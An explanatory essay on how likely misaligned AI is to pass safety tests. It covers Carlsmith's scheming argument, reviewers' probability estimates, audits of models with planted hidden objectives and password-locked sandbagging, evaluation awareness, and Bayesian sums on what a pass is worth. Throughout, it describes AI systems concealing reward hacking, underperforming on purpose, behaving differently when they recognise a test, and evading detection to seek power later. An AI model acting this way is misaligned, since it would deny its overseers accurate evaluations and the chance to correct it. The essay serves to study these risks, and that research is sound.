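In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines developers catching a model that tampers with its own reward and training it to stop. The training may instead teach the model to tamper only when it thinks nobody will find out. The test may also stop detecting tampering, because a model that foresees being corrected for it has nothing to gain from tampering during the test.

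Training can hide a fault instead of fixing it, and how often it does so is an empirical question. This argument for a high estimate is strongest when developers can check only a small part of what a system does, because the system then has more ways to score well without behaving well.

### Capability ahead of understanding

Developers rely heavily on a system's behaviour because they can't look inside it and see what it is trying to do. Carlsmith contrasts AI with bridges and planes, which engineers design part by part, using physical principles that let them predict how the whole will behave. Developers of machine-learning systems choose the size, structure and training process, then run experiments to find out what they have made.

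Interpretability research is making progress, but developers don't need it to train a larger model and probably don't need it to sell one. AI systems could therefore keep becoming more capable while developers' understanding of them falls behind. Developers would then have to judge each new system mostly by its behaviour, which a deceptive system can fake.

This argument depends on systems being too complicated for their developers to understand, and on companies being able to keep building better ones anyway. It doesn't depend on what goals the systems have. Carlsmith admits that people have made some technologies safe largely by trial and error, and he would like to see case studies of how often that happened. But he doubts that understanding how a system works would be enough. A person can know exactly how a chess program works and still not predict its next move, and Carlsmith expects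 a similar problem with any planner much cleverer than its makers.

### Warnings that never come

A developer whose tests miss a problem might still learn about it from a failure in a weaker system. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), a collection of comments on Carlsmith's 2021 report, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI risk depends on such warning shots, and that there are many ways suitable ones could fail to occur. He put the probability of premise 3 of the report at 75%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

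Carlsmith's report describes some ways misalignment could go undetected. If visible failures become rarer because systems have got better at avoiding notice, people might conclude that the early failures came from a lack of intelligence and that smarter systems have outgrown them. A system may also learn to avoid getting caught seeking power very soon after it learns that power is useful, so the period of clumsy, visible attempts could be very short or might not happen at all.

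Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects only a narrow range of ability in which an AI system could do serious damage but people could still stop it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that some abilities appear suddenly, since a system that gets 90% of the way to designing working nanomachines does not have 90% of the effect of one that succeeds. He also says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

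Carlsmith found the second comparison more convincing than the first. In his replies, he points out that the first planes flew only a few hundred feet and later ones improved gradually, so a system that could almost build nanomachines might already do impressive things. If he is right, people should see some dangerous but beatable systems first. Soares's view holds only if a system's abilities jump past that stage and its goals would lead it to use them against people.

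### When alignment isn't very hard

Someone can have a high estimate without thinking alignment is extremely difficult. Soares does think it is hard, but his review also gives a reason for pessimism that doesn't depend on this. He expects the world to respond so incompetently that it would probably fail even at a fairly manageable problem, and he doesn't expect it to react adequately to warning shots. For example, a developer might have adequate tests but run them badly, explain away the results or skip them. The system would then need no special foresight to go undetected, and would only have to be misaligned and capable enough to do great harm.

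*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives Soares's probabilities for Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument: 85% that APS systems become feasible by 2070, 95% that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy, and 95% that the deployed misaligned ones disempower humanity. The product is 77%, which Soares thought was a bit low. Most of his remaining hope came from the possibility that powerful AI would take longer to arrive than he expected.

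Carlsmith's numbers for the same three premises were 65%, 35% and 20%. Adopting only Soares's second number would raise Carlsmith's total from about 5% to 12%, and adopting only the third would raise it to 22%. So their biggest disagreement is about what happens once misaligned systems are in use. Someone could accept most of Soares's pessimism about that and still think tests catch a good share of misaligned systems.

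Soares and Kokotajlo wrote their reviews in 2021, and Carlsmith added Lifland's in October 2022, so the reviewers' estimates can't reflect tests that developers have run on models since.

### Reaching a safe state

Lifland objects to the question that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask, which is how likely a particular system, or set of systems, is to disempower humanity. He would rather ask how likely we are to reach a state in which nobody will deploy such a system. He compares this to a strategy board game, where a good player aims for positions that make a win likely instead of only trying to avoid losing. One such position might combine an agreement among the major developers to slow down, safer AI systems that watch for dangerous ones, and a great deal of alignment research.

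The probability depends on how long a period it covers. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that some developer deploys a seriously misaligned system without its tests detecting the misalignment. The chance that this happens at least once is 23% over five years and 79% over thirty. A forecaster who considers only the next few launches might reasonably give a low number, but if the yearly risk never falls, the high number is the right one, even though no single year looks alarming. Lifland thinks people hesitate to give such high probabilities because doing so feels overconfident.

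Carlsmith replied that asking whether humanity reaches a nearly ideal future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing well-aligned AI systems. But he agreed that the chance of reaching a state where nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity is important, and that his report could have emphasized it more. Lifland answered that even a forecaster who cares only about catastrophe needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent one.

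Lifland's point assumes little about any particular system, but it depends on the yearly risk staying roughly constant. If developers learn from each failure and the risk halves every year, starting from 5%, the total risk stays below 10%, however long they continue.

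## Reasons for a low estimate

Some people give a low estimate because they expect few systems to be seriously misaligned (a low m in the formula). Others expect misalignment to be common but think developers will find it in time (a high detection rate, d). Several of the arguments below support only one of these beliefs.

### Products that have to work

A badly misaligned product, such as Carlsmith's cat-killing robot, is usually a bad product, so developers have to solve part of the alignment problem before they can sell anything. Carlsmith also expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are widely used. They may even arrive too late, if people keep driving for years after the cars become safer than human drivers. He thinks a similar problem limited GPT-3, an early language model. It seemed to know a lot of basic medicine, but users had trouble using that knowledge, partly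 because OpenAI had trained it to predict text rather than to be useful.

Competition doesn't always lead companies to neglect safety. Drug companies race to be first, but Carlsmith notes that we don't see them race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, lawsuits and market forces have raised the minimum standard. Boeing, for example, lost tens of billions of dollars in cancelled orders after the 737 MAX crashes, on top of its direct costs.

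But customers can only reject faults they notice. Someone who buys a cleaning robot will find out within a week whether it is safe around cats, but not whether it would resist being switched off in a situation it has never faced. The argument is also weaker for internal deployment, where the developer doesn't have to persuade anyone to buy the system.

### Clumsy failures first

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice misalignment well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same horrible way, and they would have time to work on a solution.

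Garfinkel, who later reviewed Carlsmith's report, explains in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* why the early failures should be visible. Training changes a system's behaviour in small steps, so between a harmless personal assistant and a system that can conquer the world there should be many intermediate versions that try to seize power and fail, or that commit lesser acts of violence and manipulation. Anyone watching would penalise these. He compares this to a Bond villain who has to learn world domination the way people learn to ride a bicycle, and whom somebody would stop long before he got good at it.

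Garfinkel sees a problem with this when a system can plan, because it might make its clumsy attempts inside its own simulation of the world, where developers can't see them. Developers might not even know that it plans. He says he is confused about how much risk this adds. Carlsmith replied that a system could learn to plan by ordinary trial and error, and then plan something that nobody had rewarded. The problem is serious because the systems that worry Carlsmith are planners by definition.

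The assumption of gradual progress is fairly common even among people who are worried about AI. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how the book's position differs from that of most other worried researchers. Even proponents of AI 2027, a scenario the reviewer calls relatively extreme, expect several competing AIs that gradually become more capable and more power-seeking.

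Gradual progress makes warning shots more likely, but Carlsmith thinks it is too optimistic to rely on them. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and training may only hide it. Warning shots may also become rarer as systems get better at avoiding notice. Some developers may carry on despite the warnings, a possibility Carlsmith compares to the response to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments began discussing it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, yet the problem is still getting worse. He admits that harm from AI might be easier to trace to its source.

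Only the first two of these replies are about finding and fixing misalignment. Developers who carry on despite a warning affect the chance of deployment after a warning (k). The reply about rarer warnings weakens Garfinkel's argument most, because it makes a record with no warnings less reassuring. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that serious misalignment is common. She puts the chance of a clear warning by now at 80% if it is common, and the chance of a false alarm at 10% if it isn't. A record with no warnings should then lower her 40% to 13%. But if capable systems hide misalignment so well that the chance of a clear warning is only 30%, the same record should lower it only to 34%.

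Years without warning signs from weak systems are even less reassuring. Carlsmith points out that a system can't behave well in testing while planning to seek power later unless it understands itself, the people around it and the difference between testing and deployment. GPT-3 giving false information doesn't count as a warning shot of this kind, and the absence of such planning in GPT-3 wasn't much comfort.

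Only part of Garfinkel's argument survives. It is good for faults that systems don't hide, and fair for the first systems that try to hide something and do it badly. The incidents of 2026 may include some warning shots of this sort. If so, Garfinkel was right to expect them, and his argument now depends on what people do about them.

### Penalising power-seeking

Developers may not need to give a system exactly the right goals if they can train it never to grab power. Garfinkel illustrates this with a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Every goal the car could have about where to go requires the engine, except staying put. Yet if people penalise the car whenever it starts the engine, it will soon learn not to. Giving the car a thousand more speeds would greatly increase the number of goals that need the engine, but it wouldn't make the training harder.

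A system trained this way could be misaligned and still not seek power. In another of Garfinkel's examples, people give a system a lot of negative feedback for violence and some for walking through a fire exit, but the training building has only one fire exit. In a new building, the system walks through fire exits but remains perfectly non-violent.

Garfinkel finds human evolution more reassuring than Carlsmith does. Our ancestors were often rewarded for violence. By the high-end estimates he remembers, people who passed on their genes may have committed an average of 0.25 murders each. Yet many people find murder almost unthinkable. Developers would almost never reward an AI system for murder, and they could regularly reward it for letting people switch it off, so it might develop a much stronger aversion to murder than ours.

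Carlsmith agrees that penalising bad behaviour in training might work, and calls it one of his main sources of optimism. But he worries that a system that has learned not to kill people might freeze them instead, because nobody thought to penalise that. Developers also can't penalise everything that looks like gaining power, because they want the system to do some of it, such as learning useful information. He worries most about good behaviour that comes from bad reasoning. If a system behaves well only because it plans to seize power later, rewarding its behaviour also reinforces that plan.

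The success of training a system to dislike power-seeking depends partly on timing. If the system learns this dislike before it is capable of faking it, later training may strengthen the dislike. If it already has a reason to fake it, developers may see the same improvement in its behaviour without having gained anything.

Garfinkel also questions whether power-seeking is a natural way for AI to fail. Someone could make trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers leads to explosions by accident. Planes, however, crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. Garfinkel considers it an open question whether AI systems that kill everyone are more like exploding trousers or crashing planes. He gave premise 3 (alignment difficulty) a probability of 15%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

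### The missing case for power-seeking

Thorstad put premise 3 at 0.1% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that tests may miss some misalignment, but sees little reason to think it would be severe. For example, a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous.

Thorstad argues that people conflate several claims under the name "instrumental convergence". It is fairly easy to show that power would help agents achieve many different goals. It is harder to show that many agents would pursue power, and much harder to show that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful to almost everyone, and most people try to earn some, but very few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Carlsmith's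 argument depends on the claim about disempowerment, and Thorstad thinks nobody has given a good argument for that claim.

The best-known attempt to prove something like it is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad explains it with a simple environment in which an agent chooses once between entering a room on the left, entering a room on the right, and shutting down. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, but shutdown is a single state it can never leave. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 3 for shutdown, 2 for either of two states on the left, 1 for either of two states on the right, and nothing elsewhere. It then prefers to shut down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it prefers to go right, and if we swap the 3 with one of the 2s, it prefers to go left.

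Turner and colleagues prove that, across all the ways of reshuffling an agent's rewards, the choice that keeps more options open is best at least as often as the one that keeps fewer. Shutdown keeps the fewest options open, so in this sense most agents avoid it.

Thorstad replies that a reshuffled set of values needn't be one the agent could easily have had. Someone who helps an old lady across the road might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap the numbers on paper to describe a robber, but it isn't just luck that this person isn't one. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options creates many more criminal reshufflings without making the person any more likely to commit a crime.

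He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The same theorem implies that most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland, which would make them easy to deal with. If that seems silly because Dreamland is just shutdown with more states, then counting states was already a poor way to predict whether agents would avoid shutdown.

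This criticism is convincing against the theorem as an argument for catastrophe, but it gives much weaker support for a number like 0.1%. Even if every argument for dangerous power-seeking fails, we still don't know how common it would be, and a very low estimate needs evidence that it would be rare. Thorstad offers some evidence, arguing that models trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge are less likely to pick up absurd goals than a simple game-playing agent is. When he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a deceptive system would presumably give the same answer, as would one that understood morality without caring about it.

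### The dispute over counting arguments

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute one of Carlsmith's main reasons for worrying about scheming, that so many different goals would lead to it. They argue that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize.

One example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. The experimenters trained it on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A network could get those 992 sums right and give any answers to the rest, and nearly all the possible sets of answers are nonsense. If training picked one of these sets at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, but networks do learn to add pairs they weren't trained on.

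Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. They did this by rewarding networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were quite similar internally to the one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't work out how likely an outcome is by counting the ways it could happen. Counting relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The answer then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50% chance. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

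They also doubt that an AI system stores its goal in a separate component, which training could fill with almost anything. Belrose later explained that this was a fallback argument for readers who still want to use some version of the principle of indifference.

Critics replied in the comments that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to change its behaviour. Far more settings produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour, so counting them correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. But many goals are also simple, and most of those aren't the ones developers want.

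Another commenter wondered what counting adds once the argument relies on simplicity. The commenter also cited CoinRun, a game in which agents learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Placing the coin randomly in about 2% of the training levels was enough to fix the problem, although the agents could have learned a bizarre rule that fit those levels instead.

A defender of the counting argument replied that scheming is different because a schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so extra training levels can't rule any goal out. The CoinRun agents were far from capable of this. The commenter conceded that deception takes more computation than honesty, since a deceiver has to track both the truth and its story, and that this counts at least slightly against scheming.

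Belrose and Pope seem right that counting goals alone proves nothing. However, their evidence about generalisation doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.1%, because a schemer would also do well on new test questions. The 98.5% result shows that the network learned the task, not what a more capable network would do if it knew that nobody was testing it. Their brief remarks about how networks learn are more relevant. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it is safe to do so. If that tendency holds for much more capable systems, scheming should be rare. Carlsmith also considers arguments of this kind, comparing schemers with other models by the properties that training might favour, and his 25% estimate already accounts for his doubts about them.

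### Understanding before capability

The philosopher David Wallace wrote in his review of Carlsmith's report that he suspects understanding an AI's goals and motivations is closely connected with knowing how to build an APS system at all. He also doubts that developers will give such systems their goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, a company that doesn't understand its system's goals won't have an APS system to deploy.

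AI progress since 2021 counts against Wallace's view. Developers have built far more capable models largely by training them on data and feedback, and Thorstad, who is not a pessimist, agrees that current systems remain difficult to interpret. Wallace could still be right if these methods stop working before they produce an APS system, but each improvement they bring makes that less likely.

### How far the optimism extends

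Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, thinks it looks increasingly unlikely that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, will by itself create a coherent misaligned model (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). He is much more worried about training that rewards a model for getting results in the world over long periods, because gaining resources and power would often help it get those results. He expects that enough of this training would select for misaligned agents, and had earlier put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%.

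The sceptics in the counting dispute make a similar exception. Turner, whose theorem Thorstad criticises, has since come to criticise such arguments too. A commenter on Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) grants that very long training on outcomes could be a very bad idea, since "you train for agency, you might well get agency", but still doesn't think it would lead to doom by default. According to another comment on the post, the danger may matter less if developers first use more safely trained systems to automate safety research at about human level.

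Evidence that today's models are well behaved partly reflects how developers have trained them so far. It becomes less useful as developers rely more on training with long tasks and rewards for results.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes Hubinger as saying that he doesn't expect developers to fail if they only have to train away easily detectable problems. The piece argues that they would fail even then unless governments and companies took the risk of extinction more seriously. Both predictions assume a high detection rate, so better tests wouldn't settle the disagreement.

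### Little to find, or good at finding it

Some reviewers reached similar probabilities for opposite reasons. All the reviewers' probabilities are conditional on APS systems being feasible and on there being strong incentives to build them.

| Reviewer | Premise 3 (alignment difficulty) | Premise 4 (high-impact failures) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 26% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
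| Anonymous reviewer | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.03% |

Garfinkel and the anonymous reviewer who disliked the climate comparison give almost the same figure in the final column. Garfinkel thinks alignment probably won't be very hard. The reviewer thinks it probably will be, but expects warning shots and people's responses to them to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. Wallace gave only a 2% chance of catastrophe overall, mainly because he gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. He isn't especially optimistic about alignment, since his figure in the final column is slightly higher than Carlsmith's.

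Forecasters who give the same low estimate for different reasons should change their minds in response to different evidence. Suppose one forecaster thinks 2% of systems are misaligned and that tests catch 30% of those, while another thinks 20% are misaligned and that tests catch 93%. Both put the chance that a system is misaligned and passes its tests at 1.4%. If developers now test 50 systems, the first forecaster expects them to catch 0.3 misaligned ones on average, and the second expects 9.3. Nine catches would therefore be strong evidence against the first forecaster's view and consistent with the second's. If the tests caught none, the first forecaster would have little reason to change her view, but the second would have to accept that misalignment is rarer than she thought or that the tests don't work. She could find out which by planting known faults in some systems and seeing whether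 the testers found them.

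## How well tests find misalignment, and what a pass is worth

Several research groups have planted faults in AI models and asked testers to find them. The results are the most direct evidence about the detection rate (d), although the conditions differ from those a developer faces with a new system.

### Audits of models with planted faults

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking (getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend) and trained it to conceal this. They then challenged four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

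All four teams examined the same model, so this result does not establish a general detection rate of 75%. If the fault had been different, all of the teams might have failed to find it, or none. The teams also could not repeat the exercise, because they already knew the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues got around this by using an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Some are easy to notice, such as always flattering the user, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

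The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways: by training the model on 40,000 made-up documents about evaluations in which it had shown the behaviour, or by training it on 3,000 example conversations. The resulting models often confessed when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, using two methods. This produced 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run, it questioned a model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of its own, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

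| Tools and models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the best extra tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average across tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average across tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tool had a second AI write many pieces of text for the model to continue outside the usual chat format. It worked very well on models trained on documents but helped little with models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

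Detection sometimes depended heavily on one tool. The investigator rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers by chatting with the model. When it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model repeatedly wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

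Other tools hindered the investigator. One altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, but the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In another case, the investigator had summaries describing how a model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but it mistook this for flattery and missed the fault.

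None of these percentages is the detection rate d. The investigator had ten guesses and knew that every model had a planted behaviour. A developer testing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide which suspicions to act on. Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the experiment can't show how often the investigator would have raised a false alarm about a model without one. On the other hand, the investigator was a small model with a limited budget, and a team of specialists would probably have found more.

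### An audit with healthy models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include benign models. In this experiment, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which performed below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, though the red team could give them odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives.

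A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers, and they cleared the other sandbagger.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training helped them find the sandbagger they had missed, because a single correct answer was enough to restore its full performance. But they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the technique was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, and recommended that developers use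 it for that.

In an easier practice game, where the red team made little effort to deceive, reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked, though the blue team still missed a sandbagging model. This suggests that detection depends heavily on how well the fault is hidden. The researchers say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. The experiment is still a useful warning about false alarms, which are easy to overlook when every model in a study has a fault.

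### Planted faults and natural ones

A fault that arises by itself during training could be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs tends to change a small, readable part of a model's internals, while a natural fault might be more spread out. They also checked that each planted behaviour appeared in scenarios designed to bring it out, but a natural fault may appear only under conditions that nobody has thought of.

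Natural faults could also be easier to find, because both groups deliberately made their models hard to audit. Taylor and colleagues note that training a model directly to underperform lets it do so without first reasoning about it in writing, which leaves testers no such reasoning to read. A model that sandbags without such training might have to work out a plan, which could leave traces. But it might also change its plan in response to the audit, which would make it harder to catch.

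Another difference is that by the time developers run a final audit, they have already spent months finding faults and training them away, so the remaining faults are those that earlier checks missed. The audit will probably find a smaller share of these, just as a proofreader finds a smaller share of the errors in a manuscript that another good proofreader has already corrected than in an uncorrected one.

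An audit can find a much larger share of planted faults than of the faults that remain after developers have removed most of the easy ones. For example, an audit might find 90% of easy faults and 10% of hard ones. If researchers plant 80 easy faults and 20 hard ones, the audit finds 74% of them. But if a model began with those same 100 faults and developers have already removed 70 of the easy ones, 10 easy and 20 hard faults remain, and the audit finds 11 of the 30, or 37%.

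Audits of planted faults are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for estimating d. Even the comparisons can mislead if all the models learned their faults in the same way. In *AuditBench*, a tool that looked excellent on one group of models was of little use on another. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best represents the difficulty of auditing future systems, and they recommend trying tools on models trained in many different ways.

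### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a thorough audit may mislead evaluators about how it will behave once deployed.

Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use (*Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, 2025). They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than it gives a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which an AI was acting as an agent, for example by using software tools.

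*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on 12 newer models, with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Needham and colleagues had picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, because a question that works well for one can be almost useless for another. Some of their questions don't mention testing, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone in the real world.

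The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three families of commercial models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. This trend is worrying because it suggests that tests may become less informative as models improve.

Li and colleagues also found a flaw in this kind of measurement. All the models they compared tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which AI wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores, when ideally it would account for none. A model can therefore appear better or worse at recognising tests depending on which AI's conversations the researchers collected.

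These experiments measure whether models can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, because a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. The limit holds only if models answer honestly, and nobody has tested that.

The text models write while working gives a lower limit on how often they recognise tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs on tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If recognition generally grows during training, tests of a half-trained model may be more trustworthy than tests of the finished model the company deploys.

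### How recognition changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that recognises a test might behave better to make a good impression, but Li and colleagues point out that it might also behave worse, because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Counting how often a model recognises tests misses this difference. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that recognition takes several forms with different effects on behaviour, so a developer that reduces the total hasn't necessarily made its safety tests more accurate. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, similarly warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

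A more direct approach is to suppress the recognition and see what changes. Several groups have done this by altering a model's internal activity, and Li and colleagues report that it changed behaviour relevant to safety. Such experiments can show that recognition causes a difference in behaviour, but they require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't usually repeat them on commercial models.

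Even a system that hides its aims whenever it recognises a test could be fairly easy to catch. If it recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in the rest, it has a 99% chance of misbehaving at least once in 20 independent tests. A more cautious system might misbehave only when it is almost certain that the situation is real. If it wrongly becomes that certain in one test out of 500, it has only a 4% chance of misbehaving in any of the 20. The detection rate therefore depends on how certain a system must be before it misbehaves, as well as on how well it recognises tests. An AUROC score measures only how well it recognises tests.

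Anthropic now estimates how often recognizing a test affects what its models do. An AI investigator uses tools for reading a model's internal activity, and another AI scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects the results for four models released between July and November 2026. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

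cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the choices changed, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap. If recognition mostly makes a model ask an extra question before acting, even 43% may be harmless. If it makes the model drop a plan to sabotage somebody's work, a much smaller percentage would be alarming.

In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety published at its release, Anthropic acknowledges elevated evaluation awareness but thinks it unlikely to have significantly undermined the overall conclusions. Its main precaution was to audit the model in real software environments and on Anthropic's own code, using situations from real working sessions that gave the model good opportunities to undermine the company. This should make the tests harder to recognise, but it is weaker evidence than knowing how the model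 would have behaved without recognising them.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability given evidence. To use it here, we need the chance before testing that a system is misaligned (m), the detection rate (d), and the false-alarm rate (f), which is the chance that the tests flag an aligned system.

Take 100 systems, with m = 50%, d = 80% and f = 10%:

- Of the 50 misaligned systems, the tests flag 40 and pass 10.
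- Of the 50 aligned systems, the tests flag 5 and pass 45.

So 55 systems pass, and 10 of them are misaligned. A system that passes has a 10/55, or 18%, chance of being misaligned, down from 50% before testing.

With a detection rate of only 30%, the tests pass 35 of the 50 misaligned systems and the same 45 aligned ones. Misaligned systems then make up 44% of the 80 that pass, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass.

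The general formula is:

chance of misalignment after a pass = m × (1 − d) / [m × (1 − d) + (1 − m) × (1 − f)]

The starting probability makes a large difference. The table shows the chance of misalignment after a pass, with the false-alarm rate still at 10%.

| Chance before testing (m) | After a pass, d = 80% | After a pass, d = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 16% |
| 50% | 18% | 44% |
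| 90% | 67% | 88% |

Two people can therefore see the same good test results and agree about how well the tests work, but still disagree about whether the system is safe. Someone who thought before testing that the system had a 5% chance of being misaligned will feel reassured even by weak tests, while someone who put the chance at 90% should remain worried even after good ones.

False alarms also make a pass less reassuring. If the tests catch 80% of misaligned systems but also flag half of the aligned ones, only 25 aligned systems pass alongside the 10 misaligned ones, and the chance that a passing system is misaligned is 29% instead of 18%. The first phase of the sandbagging game was an extreme case, since the blue team cleared no benign models.

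The audit experiments suggest a range to consider for d and f, but they don't give us exact values to put into the formula. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 10%, which *AuditBench* didn't measure. If we use the study's best overall success rate, 58%, as the detection rate, a pass reduces a 50% chance of misalignment to 32%. If we use the 22% average for the hardest group, a pass reduces it only to 46%.

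The share of passing systems that are misaligned is also easy to confuse with the share of all systems that are misaligned and pass. With d = 80%, the first is 18% and the second is 10%. A developer deciding whether to deploy a system that has passed needs the first figure, while the second is for estimating, before a system is built, how likely it is to be misaligned and pass.

### Retraining after a failure

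We have assumed so far that the developer sets aside the systems that fail. In practice, it will probably retrain them and test them again. Retraining may fix a fault or may only stop the tests from detecting it, as we saw in the argument about lie detectors.

Suppose that retraining fixes 30 of the 40 misaligned systems that the tests caught. The other 10 are still misaligned, but they now pass because the tests no longer detect their faults. Together with the 10 that passed the first time, this doubles the number of misaligned systems that pass to 20, which is 20% of all the systems built.

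The developer might not notice this. If the five aligned systems that failed by mistake also pass after retraining, all 100 systems will have passed. A randomly chosen one then has a 20% chance of being misaligned, only slightly more than the 18% when 55 had passed, but the developer has 20 misaligned systems ready to deploy instead of 10.

Of the 45 systems that failed and then passed after retraining, 10 (22%) are misaligned, so a pass after retraining is slightly weaker evidence of alignment than a pass at the first attempt. If retraining had hidden only one fault in ten, 4 of the 45 (9%) would be misaligned, and the retrained systems would be safer than those that passed at the first attempt. The two groups are equally risky when retraining hides about a fifth of the faults.

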